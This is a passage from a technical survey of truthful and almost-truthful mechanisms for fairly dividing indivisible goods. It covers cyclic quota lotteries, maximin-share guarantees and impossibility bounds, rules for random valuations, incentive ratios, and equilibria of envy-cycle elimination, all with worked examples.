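To pass this limit, the table of probabilities has to depend on every agent's report. Babaioff and colleagues get such a table by averaging deterministic truthful rules. They start with the serial quota rule in which each agent in turn picks one good and the last agent also gets everything left over. They fix an order of the agents and apply the rule to each of its n rotations, so that every agent goes last once. The resulting cyclic unit-quota table gives each rotation probability 1/n. It is truthful because honesty is best in every rotation.

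In the example, the rotations are 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 1, 2. With ties broken alphabetically, they produce these probabilities:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Agent 1 now always gets a, which is worth her whole maximin share. Every agent also expects at least her proportional share. Over the n rotations, each agent takes each position once. In position k, she gets a good at least as valuable to her as her k-th best, and in the last position she gets all but n − 1 goods. Together, these bundles are worth at least as much to her as all the goods.

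The rotations can be very unfair. If three agents value nine goods equally, one gets seven goods and the others get one each. But the table then gives everyone a third of every good, and another lottery with the same table gives everyone three goods. Replacing the rotations with this lottery keeps the rule truthful because the table does not change.

In general, the replacement works as follows:

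1. In each rotation, every agent keeps the good she picks, including the agent who picks last. The other m − n goods are now available to everybody.
2. Consider the agent in position k. At most k − 1 of the piles in her best division have lost a good before her turn, so the remaining goods are worth at least n − k + 1 times her maximin share. Her pick is worth at least as much to her as any later pick. If she also got a fraction 1/(n − k + 1) of every leftover good, she would have her full maximin share.
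3. These fractions add up to Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is more than 1, so the rule divides each of them by Hₙ. For three agents, the fractions become 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11.
4. Averaged over the rotations, the new probabilities may differ from the table, because an agent may now hold part of a good that the table does not give her. The rule takes these parts back and fills the gaps with goods that the table does give her. What she loses is worth less to her than her own pick.
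5. The rule turns the fractions into whole goods with the same limits on each agent's top goods that Bu and Tao use. This step costs her at most the value of one leftover good, which is again no more than her pick.

Every agent gets at least 1/(Hₙ₋₁ + 2) of her maximin share and of her truncated proportional share (TPS) in every outcome. This fraction is about 0.21 for ten agents and about 0.14 for a hundred, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 under equal division. For two or three agents, equal division has the better guarantee.

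The rule can also output the complete lottery, which has at most nm outcomes. Each agent can then check that she receives her proportional share in expectation, and the agents can draw the outcome together.

### The ceiling for rules that use only rankings

The rotating rule needs only the agents' rankings, so the 1/Hₙ ceiling that Amanatidis and colleagues proved for such rules applies to it.

An example with three agents who report the same ranking of a very large number of goods shows where the ceiling comes from. We can sort the agents by the best good each one receives.

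- The first agent may value all goods equally. Her full share would then take a third of them.
- The second agent does not have the top good. She may value it at 1 and the others equally, at 2 in total. Her share is then about 1, which takes half of the other goods.
- The third agent has neither of the top two goods. She may value each of them at 1 and all the others at 1 in total, so that her share takes all of the others.

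The allocator cannot tell which values the agents have, so it must allow for all of these possibilities. Since 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 11/6, some agent may receive at most about 6/11 of her share. With n agents the sum is Hₙ, which gives an upper bound of about 1/Hₙ. For a hundred agents this is about 0.19, fairly close to the 0.14 that the truthful lottery guarantees.

### One more number from each agent

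Mechanisms that use a small amount of information about values can beat this bound. Babaioff and colleagues fix a target fraction α and ask each agent how many of her n best goods are worth less than α times her TPS. They call this number her deficiency, d. If she is among the first n − d agents to pick, she is certain to get a good that meets the target and needs none of the leftovers. If she picks later, a fraction 1/d of every leftover good is enough to base a guarantee on.

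If the agents pick in order of increasing deficiency, their needs add up to at most 1, and to at most 2 in any rotation of this order. When the deficiencies are public, this leads to a truthful lottery that guarantees a quarter of the TPS. When they are private, an agent could misreport hers to get a better place in the order.

The remedy is to draw the order at random. An agent lands in the last d places with probability d/n and needs 1/d only if she does, so her expected need is 1/n and the expected total over all n agents is 1. The probability that the total exceeds 2 log log n + 23 in some rotation is less than n^(−log n)/(2n), with logarithms to base 2. The rule uses the random order unless this happens, in which case it uses the order by deficiency.

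An agent can gain by lying about her deficiency only through this rare fallback. Reporting truthfully therefore gives her at least a fraction 1 − n^(−log n) of the expected value she would get from the best lie. With a hundred agents, lying can raise her expected value by only about five parts in a hundred trillion.

The almost truthful rule's guarantee is of order 1/log log n, which falls much more slowly than 1/Hₙ. But because the constants in the proof are large, the guarantee for a hundred agents is only about 1/30, whereas the lottery that uses rankings alone guarantees about 1/7. The almost truthful rule has the better proven guarantee only when there are more than a hundred trillion agents.

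### Two agents

For two agents, the cyclic table depends only on their favourite goods. If these differ, each agent gets all of her favourite and half of each remaining good. If they coincide, each agent gets half of everything. Babaioff and colleagues implement this table with a coin toss between two allocations, both of which give each agent at least 2/3 of her TPS.

Let t be an agent's TPS and f the value of her favourite good. Her total value is at least 2t. Suppose the two agents have different favourites. If f is at least 2t/3, her favourite alone gives her enough. If f is smaller, the rule splits the goods other than the two favourites by the pairing method for EF1, so her values for the two halves differ by at most f. Her bundle is then worth at least (2t − f)/2, which is more than 2t/3.

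If both agents have the same favourite, y, there are three cases:

- Both value y at 2/3 of their TPS or more. The winner of the coin toss gets y, and the loser gets everything else, which is worth at least her full TPS.
- Neither does. The rule splits all the goods by the pairing method, and the same calculation applies.
- Agent 1 does, but agent 2 does not. The rule divides agent 1's ranking, which starts with y, into groups of three. It goes through the groups and puts agent 2's favourite from each into a bundle S, stopping as soon as S is worth 2/3 of agent 2's TPS. All other goods form a bundle T.

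In the last case, S reaches its target because it would otherwise collect at least a third of agent 2's total value. Since no good is worth as much as 2/3 of agent 2's TPS, S stays below 4/3 of her TPS, which leaves more than 2/3 for T. Agent 1 is satisfied with S because it contains y. Each further good in S is worth no more to agent 1 than either of the two goods from the previous group that went to T. So T holds at least two thirds of agent 1's value for everything except y, and hence at least 2/3 of her TPS.

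Suppose agent 1 values six goods, a to f, at 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Their TPS values are 5 and 6.5. The groups are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, which gives S = {a, d} and T = {b, c, e, f}. Agent 1 values S at 11 and T at 4, both above the required 3.33. Agent 2 values S at 5 and T at 8, both above the required 4.33.

No rule can guarantee a larger fraction of the TPS, even if it is not truthful. If two agents value three goods at 1 each, each has a TPS of 1.5, and one of them gets at most one good.

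### A sixth for any number of agents

Babaioff and colleagues conjectured that some truthful lottery guarantees a constant fraction of the maximin share. Ma and colleagues proved this in September 2026, with 1/6 of the TPS. Their table is the one that handled the four-good instance on which equal division fails EF1. If Tᵢ is the set of n − 1 favourite goods that agent i names, her probability of receiving good g is

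x(i, g) = 1/n + [g ∈ Tᵢ]/n − (number of other agents who name g)/(n(n − 1)),

where the bracket is 1 if she names g and 0 if she does not.

With M as the set of all goods, her expected value is

vᵢ(M)/n + vᵢ(Tᵢ)/n − (sum of vᵢ(Tⱼ) over the other agents j)/(n(n − 1)).

Only the middle term depends on her report, and naming her true favourites maximizes it. The formula also implies that the rule is envy-free ex ante. Subtracting agent j's probability for a good from agent i's leaves only ([g ∈ Tᵢ] − [g ∈ Tⱼ])/(n − 1). Agent i therefore values her own lottery above agent j's by (vᵢ(Tᵢ) − vᵢ(Tⱼ))/(n − 1), which is never negative.

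Suppose three agents name {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, c}:

| | a | b | c | Each other good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

All three want a, so they share it equally. Agent 3 is the only one who names c, so she gets it with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Both other agents want b and she does not name it, so she gets it with probability 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0. In the five-good example, agent 1 would get a and b with probability 2/3 each, which is enough to give her at least one of them in every outcome.

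The difficulty is again in finding fair allocations that match the table. The standard rounding, which gives each agent one good from each group of n in her ranking, is not enough. Suppose ten agents each value nine large goods at 1 each and many small goods at 1 in total. Their maximin share is about 1. The standard rounding gives one agent no large good and only a tenth of the small goods. She should receive many more small goods to make up for not getting a large one.

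Ma and colleagues therefore handle large goods separately. They call a good high for an agent if it is worth at least 1/6 of her TPS, and low otherwise. The lottery then has four steps:

1. A random matching gives each agent at most one high good, with probabilities taken from the table. If her high goods have a total probability of at least 1, she always gets one and has reached her guarantee. Otherwise she is left without one with probability p, the amount by which the total falls short of 1.
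2. An agent left without a high good receives a fraction 1/k of each suitable low good, where k is the larger of 2 and 2np, rounded up.
3. The rule rounds these fractions to whole goods.
4. It hands out the remaining goods so that every probability matches the table exactly.

In the example with ten agents, each large good goes to each agent with probability 1/10, so p = 1/10 and k = 2. Exactly one agent receives no large good, and step 2 gives her half of the small goods, worth about half of her share.

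The choice of k ensures that the compensation claims on any low good total at most 1. Each agent's average claim on the good is p/k, which is at most 1/(2n), so the average claims of all agents add up to at most 1/2. The matching keeps the actual total within one claim of its average, and no single claim exceeds 1/2.

For this, the matching has to control which agents miss out together, not just how many. Suppose that among a hundred agents, ten miss out with probability 0.01 each and ninety with probability 0.1 each. On average 9.1 agents miss out, so a limit of ten would allow those ten to all miss out at once. If they value the same low goods, and these are worth only one full share in total, one of the ten gets at most a tenth of her share. Ma and colleagues therefore sort the agents by the size of their claims and limit the number who miss out among the first one, the first two, and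 so on.

Some low goods cannot be used as compensation. Agent 3 in the three-agent example can never receive b, so the rule cannot promise her part of it. Other agents may also take her low goods as their own high goods. Each agent therefore gives up claims on the most popular goods, meaning those that most agents name, and the matching hands out only a limited number of less popular goods. The limits based on popularity are nested, and so are the limits on which agents miss out, so one lottery over whole-number matchings can satisfy them all.

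The case where every good is low for an agent shows where the 1/6 comes from. Her goods are worth at least n times her TPS, and k is 2n. In the worst case, she gives up about 2n popular goods worth nearly 1/6 of her TPS each, which leaves about two thirds of the total. A fraction 1/(2n) of that is 1/3 of her TPS, and rounding can reduce this by another 1/6 of her TPS, to 1/6.

This calculation ignores what she may gain in step 4. In the instance where the calculation is tight, a single popular good from that step would raise her to about 1/3 of her maximin share, so the rule may guarantee more than this calculation gives. The original argument, which AI models helped to draft, gave 1/7.

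The table uses only the agents' favourites, while the lottery uses their reported values to decide which goods are high. Misreporting these values does not change an agent's expected value as long as she names the same goods. With up to 31 agents, the rotating rule has the better guarantee, because 1/(Hₙ₋₁ + 2) is larger than 1/6.

### Why honesty costs some of the maximin share

Even lotteries cannot pass the limits of 2/3, 6/7 and 9/10 that Babaioff and Frosh proved. The AI model GPT Astra 6.2 found the proofs by adapting constructions for chores by Zehan Lin, Biaoshuai Tao, Xiaowei Wu and Yuhao Zhang. The limit of 2/3 for two agents is exact, because the rule of Babaioff and colleagues attains it. Its proof uses four goods and three possible valuations:

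| | a | b | c | d | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 2 + ε | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Assume a truthful lottery guarantees more than 2/3 of the maximin share. For a small enough ε, every agent must then always get a value of more than 2 + ε. An agent with valuation P or Q needs either her favourite good or all three others. An agent with valuation R needs at least two goods, including a or b.

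1. Let agent 1 have valuation P and agent 2 have Q. Each must get her favourite, since otherwise one agent would hold three goods and leave the other with a good worth 1. Agent 1 has b, agent 2 has a, and they share c and d, so their values add up to at most 8.
2. If agent 1 reported R instead, agent 2 would still have to get a, and agent 1 would get b and at least one of c and d. This is worth at least 4 to her, so honesty must bring her at least 4. If agent 2 reported R, she would likewise get a and at least one of c and d, so she too must expect at least 4. Each therefore expects exactly 4.
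3. Now let agent 1 really have valuation R, while agent 2 has Q. She gets b and one or two of c and d. An agent with valuation P could get the same bundle by reporting R, and she must not expect more than 4 from it. So the bundle never contains both c and d, and it is worth exactly 3 to the agent with valuation R. The same is true if the two agents trade places.
4. If both agents report Q, one gets a and the other gets b, c and d. At least one agent gets a alone with probability at most 1/2. If her true valuation is R, reporting Q brings her on average at least (2 + ε)/2 + 4/2 = 3 + ε/2. Honesty would bring her only 3, so she gains by lying.

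Babaioff and colleagues had proved the 2/3 limit for lotteries whose table depends only on rankings. The new proof also covers tables that depend on the reported values.

The limit of 6/7 for three agents comes from a similar chain with nine goods, six of which are small and worth 1 each to everyone. A rule that beat 6/7 would have to give every agent more than 6, so each would need one of the three large goods. Some agent could then gain by understating how much she likes one of the large goods.

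For the limit of 9/10, one lie is enough. With three agents there are eight goods:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 − ε | 6 | 7 | 10 − ε |
| False report | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Suppose all three agents have the true values in the table, and a rule guarantees each agent more than 9/10 of their maximin share. If ε is small enough, an honest agent must always get goods worth more than 9, and an agent who sends the false report must get goods worth at least 9 according to that report. The goods are worth 30 − ε in total, so when all three agents are honest, at least one has an expected value of at most 10 − ε/3.

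She gains by sending the false report, because she then always gets a bundle that is truly worth at least 10. If the bundle contains f or g, this follows because she understated their values by 2 − ε and 1. Otherwise, the only bundles below 10 that meet the requirement are {a, b, h} and {c, d, e}, each worth 9, and neither leaves enough for the other two agents. The first leaves goods worth 6 − ε, 6, 3, 3 and 3, but each of the other agents would need one of the larger goods and two of the 3s, and there are only three 3s. The second leaves 7, 6, 6 − ε, 1 and 1, so one agent would get at most one of the three large goods, and 7 + 1 + 1 = 9 is not enough.

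The argument extends to more agents if we add, for each one, a good worth 10 truly and 9 in the false report. The true and false reports rank the goods in the same order apart from ties, which tiny changes to the values can break. The limit therefore holds even if all agents share one publicly known ranking and can lie only about the size of their values.

### Truthful and non-truthful guarantees compared

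The table lists fractions of the maximin share. The guarantees without truthfulness are those that Babaioff and Frosh collect from earlier work.

| Agents | Guaranteed without truthfulness | Best truthful guarantee described here | Limit for truthful rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11/12 | 1/3 | 6/7 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 6/23 ≈ 0.26 | 9/10 |
| 10 | 7/9 | about 0.21 | 9/10 |
| Very many | Approaches 1 | 1/6 | 9/10 |

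Requiring truthfulness provably lowers the fraction of the maximin share that can be guaranteed for two agents, for three, and for all sufficiently large numbers. The table doesn't show whether this also holds for four agents, because the non-truthful guarantee of 4/5 is below the truthful upper limit of 9/10. But the proof of the 9/10 limit needs only n + 5 goods, and with that many goods some allocation always gives every agent her full share, so the loss of at least a tenth on these instances is due entirely to the truthfulness requirement. For three or more agents, there is still a wide gap between the fractions that truthful rules achieve and the upper limits.

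Babaioff and Frosh also calculate how much a rule would have to relax truthfulness to pass these limits. Let δ be the fraction by which an honest agent's expected value may fall short of what her best lie would bring. To guarantee a fraction α of the maximin share, a rule needs at least the following:

| Agents | Fraction α above | δ at least | For the full share (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | (3α − 2)/(18 + 6α) | 1/24 ≈ 4.2% |
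| 3 | 6/7 | 2η/(102 + η), where η = 7 − 6/α | 2/103 ≈ 1.9% |
| n ≥ 3 | 9/10 | (10α − 9)/(10αn) | 1/(10n) |

These values are lower bounds on δ, and no known rule guarantees such fractions with δ this small. The almost truthful rule of Babaioff and colleagues is consistent with the bounds, because its much smaller δ comes with a guarantee far below 9/10. For a hundred agents, the δ required in the last row is only 0.1 percent, so the proof leaves open whether a rule that tolerates very small gains from lying could guarantee close to the full maximin share in large groups.

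## Weaker demands: valuations drawn at random and limited gains from lying

The guarantees so far hold for every combination of valuations in a class, however unlikely. For additive agents, a designer can relax the requirements by asking for fairness only on typical instances or by accepting rules under which agents can gain from some lies.

Bad instances may be uncommon in practice. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2025) cites an analysis of Spliddit, a website where people submit their own division problems. More than 70 percent of the submitted instances have an envy-free allocation, as do 93 percent of those with at least three times as many goods as agents.

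### Two agents with random values

In their 2026 paper on random valuations, Halpern and colleagues assume that each agent's value for each good is drawn independently from the same bounded, continuous distribution. They compare a rule's expected total value with the best possible total, which comes from giving each good to whoever values it most. Their results describe the limit as the number of goods grows, and "with high probability" means with probability approaching 1.

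For two agents, a simple rule does as well in the worst case as any truthful rule can. Agent 1 takes her favourite 1 − √2/2 of the goods (about 29.3 percent), and agent 2 gets the rest. This is a serial-quota mechanism, so neither agent can gain by lying. For every distribution, it achieves at least (2 + √2)/4 of the best possible total value, or about 85.4 percent.

The proof compares how highly the agents rank the goods they receive:

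| Goods that the recipient ranks in her top | Best total | 29.3 percent rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.99% of all goods | 1.71% | 0.858 |
| 10 percent | 19% | 17.1% | 0.898 |
| 50 percent | 75% | 64.6% | 0.862 |
| 58.6 percent | 82.8% | 70.7% | 0.854 |

The ratio never falls below 0.854. Any distribution amounts to a series of steps, each adding some value to all goods above a certain rank, so the same bound holds for the total value.

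The ratio reaches its minimum at the top 58.6 percent and, in the limit, at the very best goods. The proof that no truthful rule guarantees more uses a distribution with steps in these two places. A good is worth 1 with probability 0.586, a huge amount with a tiny probability p, and otherwise 0. The huge amount is 0.414/p, or 414 if p is 0.001, so an average good is worth 1. Giving each good to whoever values it more yields about 1.657 per good. Truthful rules for two agents consist of menus and swaps, and neither yields more than about 1.414:

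- When agent 1 chooses from a menu, her choice depends only on her own values. A good she leaves is worth 1 to agent 2 on average, and a good she keeps is worth at most 1 to her unless it is one of her rare treasures. The treasures add at most 0.414 per good.
- A swap needs the consent of both agents. Suppose agent 1 has one treasure among the goods in a deal. Half the time it starts in agent 2's bundle, and if the bundles are of equal size, agent 2 then refuses the trade half the time. Agent 1 therefore misses the treasure in a quarter of cases. In deals with many goods, the total is at most about 1.21 per good, and small deals also stay below 1.414.

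The 29.3 percent rule can be unfair to agent 1. If values are uniform between 50 and 100 and there are 1,000 goods, she takes 293 goods worth about 27,000 to her and leaves goods worth about 48,000. In such cases, Halpern and colleagues raise her quota to just under half. She then prefers the goods she picked to those she left, and agent 2 gets slightly more than half of the goods, chosen without regard to agent 2's tastes, so the allocation is envy-free with high probability. Agent 1 envies agent 2 under the smaller quota only if her best goods are not worth much more than the rest, so a nearly equal split loses little value in these cases. The split always reaches at least 7/8 of the best total, and 97.5 percent in this example.

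So for every distribution, one of the two quotas is envy-free with high probability and keeps at least 85.4 percent of the best total. But the designer has to know enough about the distribution to choose the right quota.

### More agents and the gambler's problem

The number 0.854 also appears in a probability problem. A gambler sees n offers one after another, drawn from the same known distribution, and must accept or reject each on the spot. A prophet sees all the offers in advance and takes the best. A prophet inequality gives the fraction of the prophet's expected reward that the gambler can secure.

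Halpern and colleagues show that serial quotas amount to playing this game once for each good, with the agents' values as the offers. When there are many goods, a quota works almost like a threshold. If three agents each have a quota of one third, agent 1 takes a good if it is in her top third. Otherwise agent 2 takes it if it is in her top half, and agent 3 takes it if neither of them does. The good goes to the first agent whose value passes her threshold, just as the gambler accepts the first offer that passes his.

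Results about gamblers therefore carry over to quotas. Theodore Hill and Robert Kertz found the figure of 0.854 for two offers in 1982. José Correa and co-authors proved in 2017 that the gambler can secure about 0.745 for any number of offers. For any number of agents and any distribution, some quotas therefore reach about 74.5 percent of the best total, and no quotas can guarantee more for all numbers of agents. No one has characterized the truthful rules for three or more agents, so Halpern and colleagues could not say whether another kind of truthful rule does better.

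The quotas behind the 0.745 result may be unfair. Equal quotas guarantee only half of the maximum total value, but every agent expects to value her own bundle at least as much as anyone else's. The last agent expects to value her bundle the same as each of the others, because the goods left for her are a random sample from her point of view. If the designer gives her slightly more goods than the others, the allocation is envy-free with high probability.

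Equal quotas fall to nearly half of the best total only when there are many agents and nearly all the value comes from rare, very high valuations. When the k-th agent chooses, a given good is still available with probability (n − k + 1)/n. Averaged over the n agents, this probability is (n + 1)/(2n), or 55 percent for ten agents. With three agents whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, equal quotas reach about 93 percent of the best total.

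### Honesty that is best on average

Under all these rules, honest reporting is each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility only requires it to be best on average over the others' valuations. With this weaker requirement, Halpern and colleagues achieve almost all of the total value by giving each good to the agent who ranks it highest and breaking ties in a fixed order.

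In the round-robin example from the beginning, agent 1 values goods a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 1 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1, 10, 9 and 2. If both are honest, agent 1 gets only a, because agent 2 ranks each of the other goods higher than agent 1 does. If agent 1 instead ranks b first and a second, she wins the tie for b and also gets a, which raises her value from 10 to 19.

Now suppose agent 1 does not know agent 2's values and considers every ranking equally likely. She wins her first-ranked good with probability 1, and her second, third and fourth with probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. She gets 17.5 on average if she reports her true ranking and 17.25 if she puts b first. In general, an agent's chance of winning a good depends only on where she ranks it and is lower for goods further down her list, so she does best by ranking her goods from most to least valuable.

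The ranking rule is envy-free with high probability, and its share of the highest possible total value approaches 1, even if the designer does not know the distribution. So when values are random, quotas lose a fixed fraction of the total only because honesty must be each agent's best strategy whatever the others report.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on agents holding certain beliefs about one another. If agent 1 knows that b is popular and a is not, she again does better by ranking b first.

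### Correlated tastes

Independent draws do not reflect that people often like the same things. Halpern and colleagues allow two agents' values for the same good to be correlated, as long as values for different goods are independent. Suppose agent 1's best 30 percent of the goods make up half of her total value, while agent 2 needs her best 40 percent to reach half. The rule lets agent 1 take slightly more than 30 percent of the goods, which gives her more than half of her total value. Agent 2 values any set of that size at less than half of her total, so neither agent envies the other. The method requires only that the agents do not rank the goods identically.

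Garg and colleagues allow any number of agents and use a lottery that is truthful in expectation:

1. The rule scales each agent's reported values so that they add up to 1, and treats them as bids from a budget of 1.
2. An agent's probability of receiving a good rises with the logarithm of her bid on it.
3. The rule divides the remaining probability for each good equally among all agents.
4. It then draws the owner of each good independently.

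The logarithm makes honest bids optimal. Suppose an agent's scaled values for two goods are 0.8 and 0.2. If her probabilities were proportional to her bids, she would do best to put her whole budget on the first good. With logarithms, she chooses her bid b on the first good to maximize 0.8 log b + 0.2 log(1 − b), which is largest at b = 0.8. The other agents' bids affect her only through step 3, by an amount she cannot influence. Minimum and maximum bids keep the logarithms within a fixed range.

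Step 3 adds the same amount to everyone's probability, so it creates no envy. The margin by which an agent prefers her own lottery to another agent's is roughly proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their bids, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Garg and colleagues assume that average values stay above a fixed level, and that any two agents' values, each divided by its own average, differ on average by at least a fixed amount. If the number of goods is then at least of the order n log n, the random draws in step 4 are very unlikely to eliminate this margin, so the allocation is envy-free with high probability.

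This lottery is truthful even without these assumptions, but it stays close to equal division. Even if an agent is the only one who wants a good, she receives it with probability at most 1/n + (n − 1)/n², which is 0.19 for ten agents. The quotas and the ranking rule use independent draws to obtain a high total, which this lottery is not designed to do.

### How much a lie can gain

The other approach keeps fairness in every instance and limits how much a liar can gain. Tao and Yang (2023), in *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond*, measure this gain with the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which any agent in any instance can multiply her value by lying. A truthful rule has a ratio of 1. In the four-good example, agent 1 raises her value under round-robin from 11 to 19 by lying, a factor of about 1.7.

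Mingyu Xiao and Jiaxing Ling proved that the ratio of round-robin is exactly 2. Suppose agent 1 values a and b at 1 and everything else at 0, while agent 2 ranks b first and a last. If agent 1 takes a first, she loses b, but if she takes b first, she can get both.

The proof that no lie gains more compares an honest run of round-robin with a run in which agent 1 lies. It tracks the goods that have been taken in the honest run but that the liar holds or can still get. Each of her turns adds at most two goods to this set, her honest pick and the good she picks instead, and neither is worth more to her than the honest pick. Another agent's turn adds a good only when that agent takes a different good out of the set, and the new good is worth no more to agent 1 than any of her honest picks so far. So she ends with at most two goods for each honest pick, neither worth more to her than that pick.

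Other fair rules can do far worse. One is Lipton and colleagues' envy-cycle elimination, which gives each good in turn to an unenvied agent. Suppose two agents both value a at 0 and b at 1. The rule hands out a first and breaks ties in favor of agent 1. If both are honest, agent 1 gets a, nobody envies her, and she gets b as well. If agent 2 claims that a is worth 1, she appears to envy agent 1 and receives b. Her value rises from 0 to 1, so the incentive ratio is infinite.

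Tao and Yang prove that no deterministic rule can both have a ratio below 1.5 and do much to limit envy. They call an allocation α-EF1 if every agent values her own bundle at least α times as much as any other bundle after some good is removed from it. Suppose a rule allocates every good, always does better than 1/2-EF1 and has a ratio below 1.5. The Control Lemma then still holds for single goods if "strongly desires" means valuing a good at least 1.5 times as much as all the others together. With seven goods, one agent therefore controls at least four. Say agent 1 controls a, b, c and d, and both agents value the other three at zero.

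1. Both agents value each of the four goods at 1. Each must get two, say a and b for agent 1.
2. Agent 1 changes her values to 10, 15, 0 and 0. She still gets a and b, since she would otherwise have at most 15 and could get 25 by reporting as in step 1. Agent 2 still needs two goods, so she gets c and d. The same holds if agent 1's values are 15, 10, 0 and 0.
3. Agent 1 has the values 10, 15, 0 and 0, and agent 2 has 0, 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 controls b and gets it. Agent 2 must get c and d, because she could secure both by reporting equal values. If she also got a, she would have had a reason to send this report in step 2, to get three goods instead of two. So agent 1 gets a and b.
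4. Agent 1 has 15, 10, 0 and 0, and agent 2 has 10, 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 controls a and gets it. Agent 2 must get b, because she would otherwise have at most 2 and still envy agent 1 for a good worth 10.
5. Agent 1 has 15, 10, 0 and 0, and agent 2 has 0, 10, 1 and 1. Agent 1 could get a and b by reporting as in step 3, so she must get both. But agent 2, who is left with at most 2, could get b by reporting as in step 4 and have 10.

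The lowest ratio a deterministic EF1 rule can achieve is therefore between 1.5 and 2, which is round-robin's ratio. At a ratio of 1.5, an honest agent may get a third less than she would with her best lie. The proven minimum slack for a lottery that guarantees two agents their full maximin share is only about 4 percent.

When valuations are submodular, a version of round-robin in which each agent picks the good that adds the most value to their bundle is 1/2-EF1 and has a ratio of n. If a bundle's value can be the product of its goods' values, no rule that guarantees any fraction of EF1 has a finite ratio. Taking logarithms turns products into sums and any fixed factor into a constant term, which is negligible when the values are large enough. A finite ratio would therefore yield a rule for additive valuations with a ratio close to 1, which contradicts the lower bound of 1.5.

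### How much a liar has to know

The incentive ratio assumes that the liar knows all the other agents' reports. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure how many of those reports she needs to know. They call a lie safe if it never leaves her worse off than honesty would, whatever the reports she doesn't know. The degree of a rule is the smallest number of other agents' reports she must know to have a lie that is safe and sometimes profitable. If knowing all of them is not enough, the rule is truthful and its degree is n.

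If reported values are capped at some maximum, a rule that gives each good to the agent who reports the highest value for it has degree 0, because an agent can report the maximum for every good without knowing anything about the others and never lose a good by doing so. If the rule first rescales each agent's reported values to the same total, the degree rises to 1 for three or more goods.

Round-robin also does poorly by this measure. It is truthful when there are at most n goods, but its degree is exactly 1 with n + 1 to 2n goods and at most 1 with more. In the example where agent 1 values a and b equally, she can lie safely if she knows only that agent 2 wants b first. Taking b first gets her at least one of the two goods and possibly both, while she gets only one if she is honest. The lie is safe only because she likes a and b equally. If she liked a slightly better, she might lose it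 to one of the other agents. For preferences without ties, Hartman and colleagues could prove only that the degree is at most n − 2.

They also construct an EF1 rule with degree n − 1, meaning that an agent must know every other agent's report to lie safely. The rule uses the binary digits of the largest reported value to pick a favoured and an unfavoured agent. Among the EF1 allocations in which nobody envies the unfavoured agent, it chooses the best one for the favoured agent. If an agent doesn't know one of the other reports, any change to her own could turn her from the favoured agent into the unfavoured one, depending on the value in that report.

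This protection comes from scrambling, and an agent who knows all the reports can still gain by lying. The rule must also solve an NP-hard problem, and it works only if agents may report arbitrarily large numbers. The degree also ignores probabilities, so a lie that backfires in one case in a million counts as unsafe.

### Fairness when agents lie well

If agents are going to lie, a designer may care more about whether the result is fair by their true values. An agent's report is a best response if no other report would get the agent more value, given what the others report. When every report is a best response, the reports form a Nash equilibrium.

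Haris Aziz and co-authors proved that round-robin always has an equilibrium. Later work showed that its equilibria preserve the rule's fairness, at least approximately, when measured by the agents' true values. In the four-good example, agent 1's lie and agent 2's honest report form an equilibrium. Agent 1 gets a and b, her best pair, and agent 2 gets c and d, which she values at 11, the same as a and b.

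Amanatidis, Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser (2026), in *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents*, study the same question for four versions of envy-cycle elimination. The standard version uses a fixed order of agents and goods. The priority version first serves unenvied agents who envy somebody else. The best-item and preferred-item versions use the same priority rule, but the best-item version gives the chosen agent the remaining good with her highest reported value, and the preferred-item version gives her the next good on a separate list that she submits. Under all four, an honest agent considers the allocation EF1 whatever the others report.

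Equilibria may not exist even in very small instances. The best-item version has none when two agents divide three goods, each worth 1 to both. Whatever they report, one agent gets at most one good and can get two by changing her report. If she is agent 2, she can report a value of 1 for the good agent 1 receives first and 0.5 for each of the others, so that she appears to envy agent 1 until she has both remaining goods. If she is agent 1, she can report that she values only the good agent 2 ranks second. The standard and priority versions have no equilibrium when two agents divide one worthless good and three goods each worth 1 to both. The preferred-item version has an equilibrium in both instances.

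Amanatidis and colleagues therefore study what a single agent gets when she plays a best response, whatever the others do. For additive agents, they prove the following guarantees by her true values:

| | Standard | Priority | Best-item | Preferred-item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF1, two agents | EF1 | EF1 | 1/2-EF1 | EF1 |
| EF1, three agents | None | Unknown | 1/3-EF1 | 1/3-EF1 |
| EF1, four or more agents | None | None | None | None |
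| Maximin share, n agents | 1/n | 1/n | n/(2n − 1) | n/(2n − 1) |

The proof for two agents uses a lie in which agent 1 claims an enormous value for a single good k. While agent 2 holds k, agent 1 appears to envy her, so agent 2's bundle cannot grow. Once agent 1 holds k, she never gives it up. Now suppose agent 1 plays a best response but prefers agent 2's final bundle to her own. Let B be the first bundle during the run that was worth more to agent 1 than her final bundle, and let k be the good that completed it. Agent 2 must have received k, since otherwise agent 1 could have used the lie to keep B. The lie would give agent 1 either B or all the goods outside B. It cannot give her more than her best response does, so it must give her the goods outside B, and these are worth no more to her than her final bundle. Agent 2 therefore gained nothing of value to agent 1 after B was complete,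 and removing k from agent 2's bundle ends agent 1's envy.

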